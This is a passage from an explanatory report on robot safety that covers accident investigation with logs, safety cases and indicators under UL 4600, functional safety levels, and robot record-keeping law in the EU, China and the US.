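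The conclusion was right, since the organisers had disconnected the power as part of the story. But the zeros could also have meant that the recorder had failed. The team recognised this in its discussion afterwards and recommended adding a heartbeat. In a real accident, investigators would have needed evidence such as a dead battery or a loose cable to choose between the two explanations.

The interviews supplied facts that the recorder could not capture, such as the manager's advice and Paul's decision to work alone. The paramedic said the stiff exoskeleton made Paul's injured arm difficult to move and took time to remove. The investigators used both kinds of evidence to recommend a minimum distance between the wearer and other workers, a rule that workers must obey a manager's instruction to stop, an alarm for failed muscle sensors, and a design that would not freeze under load if the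 power failed.

Afterwards, the investigators said they should have read the data before the interviews so that they could ask more specific questions. But they also saw a risk that an investigator who read the log first might be persuaded by it even if it was incomplete, and stop listening to witnesses. Investigators could reduce this risk by letting witnesses describe events freely first, then reading the data and interviewing them again about any differences between their accounts and the log.

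The investigators also found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand, and their team had no exoskeleton expert. They wanted software that could plot readings over time or replay them as an animation. A single performance with two investigators can't show how often the method would succeed. The performance was part of a series. Winfield and colleagues had previously used role play and human witnesses to study an accident with a virtual robot.

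### What happened and what could have happened

In all three cases, logs were most useful for establishing the order and timing of events. The two cars' data also showed what their software had determined at each point. Investigators needed interviews to learn why people had acted as they did, and company documents to find out how managers had supervised them. To judge whether an accident was avoidable, they had to work out what could have happened instead, which the logs did not record.

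Video from the Tempe car makes the road look very dark, and the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and could see much further than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle beside the road from 194 metres away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, enough to prevent the collision.

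Volvo simulated how its disabled emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided some independent support by testing the same model of car on a track with a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

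For the San Francisco accident, Exponent calculated that the taxi would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the woman. She had only just landed in its lane at that moment. Drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so a human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating, so the dragging was avoidable.

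An investigator could make a similar calculation for the hospital's delivery robot. The decision record in the earlier example contains the robot's speed and its distance from the person, but not the weight of its load or how slippery the floor was. The investigator would have to weigh the trays and test the brakes on the same floor to work out whether the robot could have stopped in time.

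## How do rules and records support a claim that a robot is safe?

The hospital has to decide before the first delivery whether its robot is safe enough to run, and it needs reasons that a sceptical outsider could check. Engineers set out these reasons in a safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the definition to Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard.

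Under this definition, a safety case applies only to one job in one place. A safety case for a robot that carries trays to ward 4 doesn't cover using it to carry blood samples, or to carry trays in another hospital.

UL 4600 also leaves open how safe is safe enough. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that under this standard, whoever writes the safety case also defines "safe", so a reader should look for that definition first. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, argues that the car industry's usual definition, "absence of unreasonable risk", sets too low a bar, and illustrates this with a choice between eating something poisonous, non-toxic or edible.

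### A small safety case for the delivery robot

The hospital's main claim might be that the robot can carry trays from the kitchen to ward 4, on dry, level floors and at up to 0.8 metres per second, with no more than a stated risk of injuring anyone. The author splits this into smaller claims, one for each hazard, and keeps splitting until each claim can rest on a piece of evidence such as a test. Here are four branches of the resulting tree, with invented figures:

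| Hazard | What guards against it | Test evidence | Logged measure that would show a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives into someone | A certified laser scanner makes it brake for anything within 0.8 m ahead | 300 stops from full speed in front of a dummy leg, with no contact | Any stop from full speed that takes more than 0.7 m |
| Robot crowds an unsteady patient | The software guard slows it to keep one metre away | 50 staged encounters in the corridor | More than one approach within a metre per 1,000 deliveries |
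| Robot breaks down in front of a fire exit | Rules forbid waiting there, and staff can push it clear | Staff cleared it within 30 seconds in every drill | Any stop longer than 30 seconds in a marked zone |
| Hot soup spills on someone | The guard limits normal braking, and the compartment has a door | 200 runs with full bowls | More than one hard stop per 100 soup deliveries |

The first row depends on the robot's stopping distance. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot travels 0.24 metres in the 0.3 seconds that the scanner and brakes take to react. It then needs another 0.32 metres to stop, if it slows by 1 metre per second every second. The total is 0.56 metres, which leaves 0.24 metres to spare.

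Suppose the hospital's cleaners start using a new floor polish, and the wheels gradually lose half their grip. The stopping distance rises to 0.88 metres, so the robot would hit someone whom the scanner had detected at a distance that used to be sufficient. The rules and software haven't changed, and the test results are still accurate for the old floor. But the log would show the stopping distance increasing. Once a stop exceeded 0.7 metres, the hospital would know that an assumption behind its tests had failed, perhaps weeks before the robot hit anyone.

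The table also doesn't cover someone stepping out of a doorway 30 centimetres in front of the robot, when the scanner can't prevent a collision. The hospital would need another branch for this case, perhaps with a soft bumper and a lower speed limit beside doors.

Written rules give people something definite to test when they argue that a robot is safe. If a hospital's robot had only a trained tendency to keep its distance, the hospital would have to choose a minimum distance before it could count violations.

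### Measures that can prove the argument wrong

UL 4600 calls the measures in the last column safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a measurement and a threshold, and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) excludes any figure that lacks a threshold or a claim, however useful. Its example is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes; the hospital's equivalent might be the share of lunches that arrive hot.

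When a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to repair the argument, whereas a guard stops or slows one robot at once. Sometimes an individual robot doesn't need to do anything. For example, Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident could be the one allowed or the start of a trend, and it takes the whole fleet's history to tell which.

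*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how UL 4600 uses these measures. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as the delivery robot's stopping distance, warn of harm before it happens. Lagging indicators alone are not enough under UL 4600. The standard also strongly recommends comparing the two kinds, so that engineers can check whether the leading indicators predict accidents.

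The standard requires developers to link each indicator's data to the version of the system that produced it, and to consider whether the indicators need updating when they update the software. The version numbers in the delivery robot's decision records would meet the first requirement. Without them, the hospital might average the stopping distances of two different controllers and miss a fault in the newer one.

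The standard also strongly recommends measuring an organisation's safety culture. Uber's supervisors would have failed such a measure before the Tempe crash, because the company recorded a check of driver videos only when the check revealed a violation. A useful indicator would have required the total number of checks.

According to Ratiu and colleagues, a company can respond to a violation by reducing its vehicles' speed, restricting where they drive, withdrawing the fleet or changing the software. An external policy makes the first two easier. The hospital could sign a rule that lowers the speed limit to 0.5 metres per second, send it to every robot that afternoon, and then investigate the polish.

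Good readings don't prove that a claim is true. The delivery robot's scanner sweeps a flat plane at shin height, so it wouldn't detect the arm of a patient leaning out of bed. The robot could hit the arm even if its stopping distances were perfect. Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of indicators to find such gaps, for example by counting the accidents that no lower-level measure predicted. Counting accidents would help the hospital improve its safety case, but only after someone had been hurt.

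UL 4600 has no ready-made list of hospital hazards. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) used light road vehicles as its worked example and noted that many of its prompts would also apply to other autonomous systems. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). For factories, Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (2026) proposes combining ethics, safety engineering and AI assurance in a single safety case.

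### Why the certified parts are the simple ones

The laser scanner in the first row of the table has a certificate that the planner lacks. Functional safety is the engineering of control systems that must work to keep people safe. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* explains that it starts from the worst thing that could happen and works backward. A greater danger requires a more reliable safety function.

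Machine builders commonly use the performance levels in a standard called ISO 13849-1, which run from a to e. Another standard, IEC 61508, uses safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level limits how often a safety function may suffer a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves it unable to act:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | None |
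| b | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 3 |

Safety scanners for mobile robots commonly reach level d. Their makers calculate the failure rate from data on the parts instead of waiting millions of hours to count failures. They use two channels that check each other, build in self-tests, and follow strict development procedures to keep out design errors, which spare hardware would not fix. All this is possible because the scanner's job can be stated in one sentence: it must send a stop signal within a fixed time whenever anything enters a marked area.

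A language model's job is much harder to specify, because nobody can list every situation in which "don't hurt anyone" requires a robot to stop. Engineers therefore have no complete specification to check the model against. Unlike the random failure of a worn part, the model's mistakes would also tend to recur in a second copy. A small change in a prompt can alter the model's answer.

The gap in reliability is also very large. Suppose the delivery robot's planner makes ten decisions an hour that affect someone's safety and gets 99.9 per cent of them right. It would make one dangerous mistake every 100 hours on average, a rate 10,000 times the limit for level d.

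A robot that uses a language model can still have certified safety functions. The certified scanner, brakes and speed limiter restrict what the planner can do, as in the Simplex architecture. The performance level applies to this equipment, not to the planner, though good planning reduces how often the equipment has to intervene. A control barrier function could also be certified, since its calculation is short, but the hospital would then need a certified measurement of the distance to each person, which a camera and a learned person detector would not readily provide.

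The hospital therefore doesn't need the same quality of evidence for every rule. Keeping a metre away from patients avoids startling them, and the software guard can enforce that distance. The scanner has to prevent a collision if the guard fails, so it needs stronger evidence.

Not every developer works this way. An industry participant quoted in Semiconductor Engineering says companies in Asia are "not waiting for functional safety" and are building what they can to show that the technology works. According to James (2026), Koopman said at a June 2026 conference that everyone was struggling with how to design and evaluate safety in robotaxis, household robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world.

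### Which standard covers which robot

Three international standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, divide up much of the field:

| Standard | What it covers | Status | Does it fit the delivery robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, and the workplaces built around them | Published in 2025, replacing the 2011 editions | No. It excludes healthcare and service robots in places open to the public |
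| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable robots and robots that carry people | Published in 2014; ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally | The closest of the three |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance to stay upright | A draft | No. The robot stands on its wheels without help |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 states functional safety requirements more explicitly than the previous edition. It also includes ISO's formerly separate guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. A factory that buys a conventional robot arm therefore has a fairly complete set of rules to follow.

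The usual last resort for an industrial arm is to cut the power and apply the brakes, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay on its feet. To reach a safe state, it may have to crouch or sit down, which takes time and depends on the balance controller. If that controller is a learned model, the safety function depends on a kind of component that engineers find hard to certify. ISO 25785-1 is meant to address robots of this kind, but it is still a draft, so a maker can't claim compliance with it as they could with a published standard.

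Researchers have mostly studied aspects of robot safety other than rules and records. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with standards, which lag behind the technology.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the hospital's robots have run for 10,000 hours without injuring anyone. This record supports a weaker claim about the injury rate than the hospital might hope.

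If injuries happen independently at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 hours without an injury, the upper bound is 3 injuries per 10,000 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. Ten robots that each run for 20 hours a day would reach 10,000 hours in 50 days. At the upper bound, they would injure about 22 people a year.

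| Injury rate to rule out, per hour | Clean hours needed | Time for 10 robots | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 days | Half a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 41 years | 5 months |

A single injury raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 4.7 million hours to support a rate of one injury per million hours.

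The calculation also assumes that the log records every injury. If half of them go unrecorded, perhaps because the robot doesn't detect when it brushes against a leg, the bound doubles to 6/n. The hours counted in n should exclude time spent on a charger.

Leading indicators provide information sooner because they occur more often. If the robots make 40 unusually long stops in 10,000 hours, the hospital can estimate the rate of long stops fairly well and see whether changing the floor polish reduces it. The hospital still needs a separate argument about how often a long stop leads to an injury.

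### When old hours stop counting

The formula also holds only if the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose the hospital replaces its learned controller every three months, roughly as often as the leading ones now go out of date. Ten robots would collect about 18,000 hours on each version. If the count restarts with every replacement, the bound never falls below about 1.7 in 10,000 per hour, however many years the robots run without an injury.

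The hospital can try to count some of the robot's operating hours from before an update. If the update changed only the robot's voice, and the hospital can confirm from the log that the scanner, brakes, guard and controller were the same versions as before, there is a good case for counting all the earlier hours. If the update replaced the controller, those hours are still some evidence about the scanner and brakes, but much weaker evidence about how often the new controller will create situations in which they are needed.

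A new site causes a similar problem, even if it is in the same building. If the robots have spent 9,900 of their 10,000 hours in quiet corridors and 100 in the emergency department, the bound for the emergency department is 3 in 100 per hour. Averaging across the two areas would hide this higher bound. The hospital should record where each hour took place and calculate a separate bound for each area.

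Environments also change on their own. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks whether the definition of a safety case is broken, because it presumes a given operating environment, while autonomous systems meet unexpected obstacles and new types of vehicle. External rules can partly address this problem. The hospital can forbid its robot to leave the mapped corridors or drive on a floor that staff have marked as wet, which keeps it closer to the conditions the evidence covers. But the robot can obey such a rule only if it can tell that the conditions have changed.

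### Injuries and failed safety functions

The hospital's injury rate isn't comparable to the limits for performance levels, although both are rates per hour. When a scanner fails, usually the planner still stops the robot in time or the corridor is empty, so no one gets hurt. Injuries can also happen while the scanner is working perfectly, for instance when a robot stops so abruptly that a person walking behind trips over it.

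Suppose the scanner fails dangerously once every 100,000 operating hours, ten times the rate level d allows. Staff test it every 20 operating hours, so an undetected failure lasts 10 hours on average, and the scanner is not working for 1 hour in 10,000. If the robot needs the scanner to prevent a collision once every 100 hours, a collision will happen about once in a million hours. The hospital could therefore have an excellent injury record with a scanner that falls well short of its required level. If the hospital moved the robot to a crowded ward, where the scanner had to prevent a collision every hour, the collision rate would rise a hundredfold.

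Logs can provide a more direct test of the scanner if they record every time it had to act. As with hours, if there are no failures in n attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per attempt. The 300 successful test stops in the safety case show only that the scanner and brakes probably fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Testing each of ten robots once a day would give 3,650 tests a year and, if all succeeded, bring the bound below 1 in 1,000 for that version of the equipment and that kind of obstacle. Evidence for the much lower failure rates required by level d has to come from the scanner's design and the data on its parts.

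### Auditing robots that clean hospital ventilation

Few researchers have examined what an auditor could establish about a real learning robot. An early attempt, *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), examined the vision system of GARMI, a care robot still in development. The robot's designers had analysed the ethics of the project in depth, but they had not yet documented their data and models well enough to make the whole system auditable. The audit helped them identify what they needed to document.

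*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) examines robots that clean ventilation systems in European hospitals. These robots use reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error as software rewards it for good results. Developers do much of this training in simulation, where a crash damages nothing.

The team's framework turns obligations in the European Union's AI Act into criteria that an auditor can check at each stage of a robot's life. The obligations on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after the robot goes into service correspond closely to parts of the delivery robot's safety case. An auditor could check that somebody had identified the hazard of a blocked fire exit, that staff could stop and move the robot, and that the hospital was logging long stops and responding to them.

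The auditor can't establish from such checks that the learned controller will behave safely in a real duct. Lucaj and colleagues conclude that compliance evidence from simulation doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. They also conclude that existing audit methods, designed mainly for ordinary software and for models trained on labelled examples, are insufficient for robots. A simulator could supply three million clean hours in a few days, but the resulting bound of one in a million would apply only to the simulator, which might leave out loose dust, a dented panel or a worn wheel.

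The controller is also opaque, with no readable rule that makes the robot stop at an open shaft. A further difficulty is that several organisations may share responsibility. If one company trains the controller, another builds the robot and a hospital operates it, each may hold only part of the evidence.

Lucaj and colleagues found that starting audits early in development helped with both compliance and system design. That fits the experience with GARMI, because a team can't log a training run after it has finished. They also call for audits that suit the setting rather than one procedure for every AI system. One case study can't show how well their framework would work on a humanoid or a delivery robot, but the framework gives auditors a starting point while official technical standards are missing.

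The European Union has since changed the law behind the framework. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies the high-risk requirements directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, human oversight and monitoring in service, to apply by 2 August 2028. The audit criteria may therefore still largely apply, but under a different law. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, cautions that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

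The change does not cover medical devices, as Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* (2026) explains, so a surgical robot may have to satisfy both sets of rules. A duct-cleaning robot and a tray carrier would normally count as machinery. Until the EU recognises or adopts technical standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation, their makers can support a claim of compliance with that regulation by using those recognised or adopted under the AI Act.

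## What must robots record by law?

From 20 January 2027, new robots sold in the European Union as machinery must record changes to their software, and some must also record how their safety systems reach decisions. China has proposed a compulsory recording standard for humanoid robots but has not adopted one. In the United States, companies must report many injuries, but rules on what the robot itself must store are rare outside self-driving cars. Most of these duties are narrower than the decision record described earlier, so an operator that keeps only what the law requires may still be unable to explain an accident.

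### Changes to a robot's software

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) sets health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it to use. The recording duties, in Annex III, sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, fall on the manufacturer, which can include a hospital that builds a robot for its own use. The regulation excludes cars, aircraft, ships, machines designed for the military or police, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes many household appliances, probably including robot vacuum cleaners, but not delivery robots.

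Section 1.1.9 applies to machines with or without AI. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easy to obtain at any time. It must also collect evidence when someone intervenes in its software or changes its configuration, whether or not they have permission. If a technician shortens the delivery robot's stopping distance in its settings, the robot must keep evidence of the change. A similar duty covers hardware that gives access to critical software, which could include the maintenance port an intruder might use to bypass the guard.

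Section 1.1.9 covers software installed on the machine and the machine's configuration, but lawyers could argue either way about whether that includes rules the robot fetches from a hospital server or from Ethereum. A maker can avoid the argument by having the robot log a hash of its rules every time it loads them.

Section 1.2.1 also requires the control system to keep a tracing log of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale or into service. The log must remain available for five years after the upload. If the hospital installs version 2.5 of the guard on 1 March 2027, the entry must remain available until 1 March 2032, and version 2.6 will start its own five-year period.

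The five-year rule for versions covers only safety software. It would cover a guard that carries out a safety function, but it might not cover a new planner or prompt, even though either could change how often the guard has to intervene. Section 1.1.9 would still require evidence that someone had changed the planner, but it doesn't say how long that evidence must be kept.

Annex III also restricts changes to the rules. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the control system must prevent later changes to settings or rules, by an operator or the robot, that could create a hazard. A compliant delivery robot might let the hospital raise its one-metre distance to two metres but reject a reduction to 10 centimetres. Software that loads whatever rules a smart contract's owner last published, without checking them against such limits, would be hard to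 reconcile with this requirement.

### Safety decisions

If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate at varying levels of autonomy, its control system must also record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year after collection.

The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". The term could cover only robots that keep learning after they are sold, or any robot whose behaviour comes from machine learning, even if the maker has frozen the model. Most of the robots in this report would fall under the broader reading, but many would fall outside the narrower one.

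The duty is also limited to systems that perform a safety function. In the example of the robot that stopped for a person in the corridor, the guard's verdict would belong in the one-year record if the guard counted as a safety system, but the planner's proposal to wait and its stated reason might not. Annex III separately requires such robots, where relevant, to tell their operators what they are going to do and why, but it doesn't require them to store the explanation.

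How much a maker must store depends on what counts as data on a decision. One two-kilobyte record a second, for 20 hours a day, comes to about 53 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. Including every uncompressed image from the example camera would bring the total to about 730 terabytes a year. Annex III doesn't specify the fields, format or recording rate, so technical standards or guidance will have to specify them.

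Both the five-year log and the one-year record exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies with Annex III, if the authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions don't give an injured person a right to the data, though other laws may.

### The AI Act's logging rules

The EU's AI Act has broader logging rules for the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify new risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during use, as set out in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article.

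Article 12 leaves the choice of events to the maker, with one exception. Systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. A security robot that looks for known faces would need these entries, but a robot that only avoids faces would not.

A system must be able to log events throughout its lifetime, but individual entries don't have to be kept that long. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The software company Flux Point Studios explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that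 use the system. Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their own control, and other laws, especially on personal data, can change the period.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as remote identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the second group.

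Makers of older designs can avoid the duties for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a surgical robot before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A maker that replaces its robot's AI model every few months may lose the exemption quickly, depending on which updates count as significant.

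Under the AI Act, AI in a product is generally high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The delivery robot's planner could count as a safety component even though its purpose isn't to keep people safe, because the Act's definition includes parts whose failure would endanger someone. The maker could argue that it doesn't count, because the certified scanner would stop the robot whatever the planner did. If an authority accepted this argument, the recommended design, which puts a simple safety system around a capable planner, would also reduce the record-keeping the law requires for the planner.

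### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus will replace the AI Act's high-risk rules for machinery with requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's Article 19 on keeping logs, its Article 73 on reporting serious incidents, and the section that contains Article 12.

Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to keep logs, is not on the list. This could leave a gap when a robot's logs are on the server of the hospital that operates it. The maker might have no duty to keep them because it doesn't control them, and the hospital might have none because the list omits the deployer's duty. The Machinery Regulation's own one-year retention rule would still cover records of some safety decisions. Member states could also fill the gap, since they can set requirements to protect people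 who use machinery.

The change in how the AI Act treats machinery doesn't exempt robots entirely. It concerns only AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. If a patrol robot also identifies people by their faces, the Act lists that use separately as high-risk, so Article 12 should still apply to it directly.

Supporters of the change did not want makers to have to follow two laws for one machine. EUROGIP quotes the aim of avoiding "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) described the result for machinery as "no overlapping rules". Without the change, for example, the maker of a learned braking system could have had to keep safety-decision data for a year under one law and event logs for at least six months under the other, with each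 law describing the contents differently.

Trade unions objected. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The introduction to the Omnibus supports this point by listing provisions that let companies build their AI risk assessments into existing safety procedures. Ståhl and Romani also warn that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the old safeguards. Makers can rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but these standards can't create protections that the law doesn't contain.

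Their example is a forklift truck with AI-controlled emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to brake. Afterwards, no record shows whether the fault was in the sensors, the training data or the AI system.

The Machinery Regulation partly covers this example. A new forklift sold after 20 January 2027 would have to keep a year of data on its safety decisions if its braking system counted as self-evolving. But that provision would not give the driver or the safety representative a right to the data, although Ståhl and Romani want both to be able to investigate. The forklift's data also might not reveal a fault in the training data, because finding one would require records from the model's development.

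The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for all regulated products to August 2028. Machinery would therefore not have had to follow them any sooner if it had stayed directly under the AI Act, although Ståhl and Romani describe the period until then as a two-year limbo. The bigger risk after that date is that the Commission will be late or its requirements will be weak, because the AI Act's own rules will no longer apply to machinery as a fallback.

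### China's proposed standards for humanoids

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a list of nine proposed compulsory standards for humanoid robots. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether these projects should go ahead. No company has to comply with the proposed standards yet.

One of the nine standards covers data recording. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, lists the others as ethics, electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data and management of the whole machine. Stan gives no details of what the recording standard would require, such as which events to record, at what rate, or how long to keep the data, so its title alone does not show that it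 requires an audit log.

According to the state news agency Xinhua, the proposed ethics standard would cover how to trace responsibility, and each robot would have a unique code that nobody can alter. Stan explains that the code should let investigators trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible. The code can identify the robot and its maker, but it can't show what the robot sensed or why it moved.

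The ethics standard would also require robots to delete data within set time limits, encrypt biometric data and protect people automatically in private settings. When an owner scraps a robot, its data would have to be destroyed beyond recovery. These rules could conflict with a recording standard that required robots to keep images after an accident. Suppose a humanoid carer drops a patient, and the patient complains three months later. If the deletion limit for bedroom video were 30 days, the most useful evidence would be gone. The two standards will need consistent exceptions, such as letting a robot preserve a short, encrypted recording when it detects a fall.

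China already has an identity scheme for humanoids. In June 2026 Xinhua reported on a new standard for managing them from production to recycling, drawn up under a committee of the same ministry. It gives each robot a permanent 29-character code. Robots sold or used in China must be registered on an information system. A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must relink the code to the robot and repeat the tests. By the time of the report, the scheme's online platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies.

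Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, said that without a reliable, real-time chain of data it is hard to tell whether a user's mistake or a faulty product caused an accident. The code supplies part of that chain. For example, it would show that a humanoid had received a new arm, but not whether the arm later followed its commands. The standard is worded as a set of obligations, but Xinhua describes companies and cities signing up to it and doesn't mention penalties for those that don't.

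The number of a Chinese standard often indicates its legal force. "GB" marks a compulsory national standard and "GB/T" a recommended one. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that regulators approved six humanoid standards in the autumn. The one it names, on how robots perceive their surroundings, is GB/T 48317.2-2026, so it is a recommended standard.

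The science ministry's ethical guidelines of 30 November are not compulsory either. People's Daily describes them as a reference for research institutions and scientists. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for ways to pause, adjust or stop a robot and for labels that clearly identify it as one. Xinhua's Chinese-language report says developers of highly autonomous robots should also define which decisions need human confirmation.

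The guidelines' advice on records is mostly about development. According to Science and Technology Daily, developers should record who is responsible for what throughout a project. If they make a major technical change, add functions, increase a robot's autonomy or move it to a new setting, they should repeat the risk assessment and, where necessary, repeat and record the ethics review. For the hospital, such a record could show why the maker thought a new planner was safe, but not what the planner did on the way to ward 4.

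### What automated cars must record

Lawmakers have gone further with cars. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and drive it without continuous input from the driver, who must be ready to take over. Each car needs a data storage system for automated driving, which records a list of events:

| Event | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|
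| The system turns on or off, and how | Whether the driver or the system was in control |
| The system asks the driver to take over, and why | Whether the driver had a warning |
| The system reduces or ignores the driver's input | Why the car didn't respond to the driver |
| An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends | Whether the system reacted to immediate danger |
| The system begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre | Whether it tried to reach a safe state |
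| The car detects a collision, or triggers its crash recorder | When the impact happened |
| The system or the car has a severe failure | Whether a known fault came first |

Each entry includes the date, the time to the nearest second and, where appropriate, the reason for the event. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version. When storage is full, the newest entries replace the oldest. The data must survive a serious crash and loss of main power, and the maker must protect the data against manipulation.

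This list is well suited to finding out whether a person or a machine was driving, but much less useful for finding out why the machine made a mistake. In the Tempe crash, a recorder that kept only these events could have shown that the system was on and when it detected the collision. It would have left out the software's changing classifications of the woman, which were the main evidence of what had gone wrong.

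Regulation 157 applies to one kind of system with a driver in the seat. UN members have since drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving, including cars without a driver. China has its own compulsory standard, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It specifies what an automated car's recorder must capture, how it must store and secure the data and let investigators read them, and how well it must withstand a crash. The proposed recording standard for humanoids could follow this model, but a humanoid would need to record different events, such as losing its balance, dropping an object or touching a person.

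California's vehicle code instead requires a self-driving car to have a separate mechanism that stores its automated system's sensor data, covering at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be stored in a read-only format and kept for three years after the collision. Thirty seconds of data would take up little of the delivery robot's storage, so a similar rule would be practical.

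Even this rule would miss important evidence if a company kept only the minimum. In San Francisco, the Cruise taxi dragged the woman after it hit her. A recording that ended at the moment of impact would have shown a collision that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided, but not the dragging, which an alert driver would have prevented. A recording rule for robots should therefore also cover the time after contact, until someone has made the robot safe.

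### Reporting duties in the United States

Since 2021, a standing order from the road-safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, but it doesn't specify what the car's computers must store beforehand. The June 2025 version gave companies five days to report the most serious ones. The false report that Cruise admitted filing was a response to this order. Federal rules for conventional crash recorders apply only if the maker chooses to fit one.

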